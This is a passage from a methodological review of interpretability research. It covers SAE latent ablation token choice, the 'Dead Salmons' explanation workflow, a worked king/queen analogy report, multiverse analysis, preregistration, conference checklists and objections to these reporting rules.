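These six rules do not cover every default. When researchers switch off a latent to see how much it matters, they must choose a token at which to measure the effect, because a latent is usually active on many. They tend to choose the token where it is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that this token depends on the SAE. Comparing two SAEs this way mixes a difference between SAEs with a difference between tokens.

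Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B from the same starting weights, varying one training choice at a time. A pair of these SAEs gave the same token for a given latent only 13.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent for random picks among the tokens where the latent was active. Differences between SAEs on particular latents accounted for 7.6 per cent of the variance in the measured effects. That share fell to about zero when Noël measured all six SAEs at a common token. On a second Gemma model, it fell from 11.9 to 2.4 per cent, or to 6.3 per cent with another way of choosing the common token.

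Noël therefore asks researchers to report the token and how many tokens they tried. Noël also asks them to divide each effect by the size of the change they made to the model's vector, leave out special tokens, and give the range of results across training choices. Some of these steps can reverse a conclusion. In one comparison, dividing by the size of the change raised the effect of rare latents from a trained SAE from 0.68 to 1.69 times that of latents from a randomised one. Including the special token at the start of each text changed a published SAE's explained variance from 0.863 to −3.5.

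The study also shows how to handle a filter. Only 55 per cent of the latents on the first model and 35 per cent on the second were active at a common token in all six SAEs, so Noël had to drop the rest, and did so on both sides of the comparison. Latents that passed the filter only with a larger sample of text were less consistent across SAEs, so the filter probably made the problem look smaller than it is.

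### The "Dead Salmons" workflow

Each of these rules catches a known kind of failure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a workflow for any claim about a network's internals. It treats an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, and asks researchers to declare three things:

- **The target (μ):** the behaviour they want to explain, and the questions about it that a good explanation should answer.
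- **The admissible explanations (E):** for example, all linear probes, or all subsets of the network's components.
- **The error measure (D):** how they score the difference between the network's answer and the explanation's.

The error of an explanation e is then its average error over questions q drawn from the target:

L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Researchers then report the error left by the best explanation. If it is large, no explanation of the declared kind fits well. They also report whether other explanations fit equally well, how much the result varies across seeds, datasets and analysis choices, and how it compares with null models. Finally, they state the scope of the claim, such as whether it describes the network or identifies a cause.

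An example from the paper shows why the target matters. A tiny network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Its output therefore always equals its input. Four explanations are possible, depending on which units supposedly matter, and a researcher tests each by setting the remaining units to 0. If both inputs are equally common, the errors are:

| Units that supposedly matter | Ordinary inputs | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
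|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B alone | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three explanations fit the ordinary inputs perfectly: A alone, B alone, and "A and B". Testing more ordinary inputs will not separate them, and A alone is as simple as B alone, so simplicity is no reason to prefer one over the other. A researcher who tested only ordinary inputs should report all three explanations. Adding the other two columns to the target leaves only "A and B".

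Under this workflow, researchers can still declare a target that favours the explanation they prefer, but readers can see that they did. Researchers don't have to use the notation, as long as they could state their three choices if asked.

The paper also argues that following these rules need not take much computation. Methods applied to a finished model don't require retraining it. Several nulls, such as shuffling the labels or rotating the vectors, take at most one extra pass through the network, and researchers can estimate uncertainty by resampling vectors they have already stored. Twenty null draws are enough for a p-value below 0.05.

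This argument works well for probes and similarity scores but less well for SAEs, which researchers have to train. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train each SAE. Following their protocol with three seeds means training 12 SAEs instead of one, which would take 144 hours. Training an SAE on each of 20 random networks would take 240 hours. That is little computing time for a well-funded laboratory, but it might be a burden for a student.

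### A sample report for "king" and "queen"

The table applies the rules and the workflow to the field's best-known claim. The accuracies come from Nissim and colleagues, the baselines from Linzen, and the null test from Fournier and colleagues.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In word2vec embeddings of Google News, a roughly constant offset leads from male words to female ones, such as from "king" to "queen" |
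| Target | The 19,544 questions in the Google test set, including 506 about male and female words |
| Admissible explanations | The offset of the example pair, added at full strength |
| Error measure | Share of questions where the top-ranked word is wrong |
| Restriction | The solver may not return the question's own words |
| Remaining error | 26% with the restriction, 79% without it |
| Answer for "king" | "Queen" with the restriction, "king" without it |
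| Trivial baselines | Missing for these embeddings. On similar ones, the usual method scored 60%, IGNORE-A 31% and ONLY-B 24% |
| Null test | Shuffled pairs on a second test set. Pairing consistency was 0.85 for inflectional relations and 0.56 for encyclopedic ones, where 0.5 is chance |
| Uncertainty | The 506 questions combine only 23 word pairs (23 × 22 = 506), so they are far from independent |
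| Selection | "King" and "queen" are a famous pair, not a random one. The score on all 506 questions is missing |
| Scope | Describes the geometry of the embeddings, not whether any program uses the offset |

The gaps in the table matter as much as the numbers, because the claim is about gender but most of the evidence concerns other relations. A paper with no room for the table could still include this sentence: "The embeddings solve 74 per cent of analogies when we exclude the question's own words as answers and 21 per cent when we allow them."

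### Multiverse analysis

The sample report varies only the exclusion rule. In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the defensible options for every choice, run all the combinations and report how many support the claim. The hypothetical team that probed for tense would run 96 combinations, from two sets of inputs, two ways of reading out a vector, two scores and twelve layers. Researchers often show the results in a specification curve, which plots every result and marks the choices that produced it.

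Other fields have used the method more. For *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), AI agents reanalysed 324 papers that study the effects of 13 events, such as a change in trading rules that applied only to some shares. The agents rebuilt the data and ran 62,409 alternative analyses. For papers that claimed an effect in a particular direction, an average of 68 per cent of the alternatives found an effect in that direction, but only 25 per cent also had a p-value below 0.10. In 16 per cent of these papers, changing a single choice reduced the share of analyses in which the claim held from at least half to no more than a tenth.

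Some of this fragility may come from the rebuilt data. The agents reproduced only 42 per cent of the original estimates using the papers' own choices. Claims they could reproduce held up in 41 per cent of the alternatives on average, compared with 14 per cent for the rest. Even among reproduced claims, support fell from 64 per cent with one choice changed to 47 per cent with three or more.

Smaller studies also find that results depend strongly on analysis choices. In *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025), few combinations of choices gave an outcome similar to the original study's, largely because of decisions about how to model time. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) offers a way to measure how much each decision affects the result, including decisions that are harmless on average but change the result badly in rare combinations.

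These results show that findings depend on analysis choices, but not that multiverse analysis makes false findings less common. A claim may be true even if only a low percentage of analyses support it. Suppose a real effect appears in 18 of 20 sensible analyses. If someone adds 80 poor ones and the effect appears in 8 of them, support drops from 90 to 26 per cent. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or badly justified ones, can hide meaningful effects, and that no single multiverse is correct.

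A more serious weakness for representation research is that all the combinations can share a default. If all 96 versions of the tense study compare the probe with random guessing, all 96 may look impressive. Similarly, a multiverse that varies embeddings, test sets and vector sizes would miss the effect of the exclusion rule unless someone included that rule as one of the choices.

### Preregistration

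To preregister a study, researchers file a dated plan before they see the data, stating their hypothesis, their analysis and what would count as success. The evidence that this changes published results is fairly strong. In medicine, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published after 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. In psychology, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) found that about 44 per cent of registered reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results, supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96 per cent of ordinary papers.

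Neither comparison was a randomised experiment, and fewer positive results do not necessarily mean fewer false ones. Researchers may choose the registered format for ideas they already doubt, and medical trials changed in other ways after 2000. Still, the differences are hard to explain unless selective reporting produced many of the earlier positive results. *On Decision-Valued Maps and Representational Dependence* (2026) adds that results can remain unstable under preregistered protocols, because researchers still make choices that the plan does not mention.

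Preregistration would have stopped the team studying tense from picking the best of twelve layers. However, it does not remove the effect of a default such as the exclusion rule, because the rule gives the same score whether or not the plan includes it.

Some recent interpretability papers disclose which predictions and analyses were planned in advance. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), on which rules survive a language model's training, lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. It also names results that would count against its claims. Seven of these applied, and two occurred. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), on auto-interpretability scores, lists the analyses that were not preregistered. Noël kept a log of predictions, marked the entries written afterwards, and withdrew five claims during the project. Noël also found that every proposed mechanism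 that had held up on 96 text sequences failed on 384.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers need a plan even more when an experiment costs only a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because high costs used to discourage them from trying many versions. The same reasoning applies to probes and latents, which researchers can test by the thousand.

### Checklists and uptake

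NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has authors complete a 16-question checklist, and Korznikov and colleagues include theirs with their paper. Authors have to explain how they chose their settings and what their error bars cover. They should also disclose whether the project used more computing power than the reported experiments did, for instance on failed experiments. The checklist doesn't require a null model or the number of examples filtered out. A paper that reported 74 per cent on analogies could satisfy it by mentioning the exclusion rule once.

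Several 2026 proposals would require more. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want conference checklists to cover causal claims about a model's internals. Authors would say whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions it needs, test them or say what would refute them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a minimum standard under which an explanation fails if it still holds after the labels or weights are randomised. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which covers AI evaluations in general, includes baselines, sensitivity analyses and criteria fixed in advance. Genomics guidelines already call for a random baseline. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) argues for correcting scores for chance as well, because a task's design partly determines the score.

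There appears to be no count of how many interpretability papers follow the six rules, but three audits from 2026 cover related practices. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its answers, 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method and 56 per cent claimed to test whether explanations were faithful to the model being explained, but only 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation should achieve. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 38 per cent used sanity checks and 44 per cent said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

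Lin and Liu report that none of 30 interpretability papers had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as titles, where such a section would not appear. In a smaller audit that also covered the main text, none of ten hand-picked papers had such a section, though six discussed some assumptions. Noël checked five papers that measure the effect of switching off a latent and found that only one reported which token it used, and its researchers had chosen that token by hand. Noël's first draft had not reported the token either, and its main conclusion no longer held once Noël controlled for it.

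### Objections

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* would exempt exploratory studies, which generate hypotheses instead of testing them, from these rules, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* asks only that researchers label exploration. This is reasonable for the rules that take the most work, since training 12 SAEs to follow up every hunch would slow the search for ideas. But people repeat striking examples without the label. Exploratory papers should at least show all N answers or state how many latents someone looked at, since this takes only a sentence and doesn't slow the research.

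Researchers can also choose a null to suit their conclusion, and even an honest choice can mislead. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compares switching off selected attention heads with switching off random ones, using a single random draw. Eight more draws on the language model OLMo 1B gave almost the same result, but on Pythia 1B the result depended mainly on the draw. The paper recommends at least five draws when a random control has a large or unexpected effect.

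Defenders of a finding can make it look stronger by choosing a null that anything would beat, and critics can make it look weaker by choosing a baseline that has learned a good deal, such as Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen decoder. Reporting several nulls and stating which explanation each one tests reduces this problem, though it doesn't remove it, by letting readers see and dispute the choices.

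Lin and Liu acknowledge that long reports may go unread or turn into boilerplate. They may even encourage concealment. Gao and Xiao worry that if referees expect a result to pass every check, authors will report only the checks it passes. In their sample, authors said nothing about 42 per cent of the choices that an AI agent rated most threatening to their claims. The best answer is probably to put one or two decisive numbers next to the headline score and the rest in a structured file, so that others can recompute the results. AI agents can now work through such files in place of human readers. Gao and Xiao's agents worked through hundreds of articles, whereas human teams in an earlier project needed an average of 13 working days to reproduce one article and check its robustness.

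Some researchers think better methods matter more than better statistics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many of the better methods, such as random baselines and limited-capacity probes, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. Better methods may also be hard to recognise. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that deep learning advanced without much theory because benchmark accuracy showed what worked, and they argue that explainability has no comparable signal.

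The objection is stronger when the problem is not statistical. In the two-unit network, no error bar or null model can show whether A or B produces the output. Finding out takes a better experiment, one that forces each unit to 1 in turn. But a researcher who reports only "A alone", with an error of zero, has no reason to run it.
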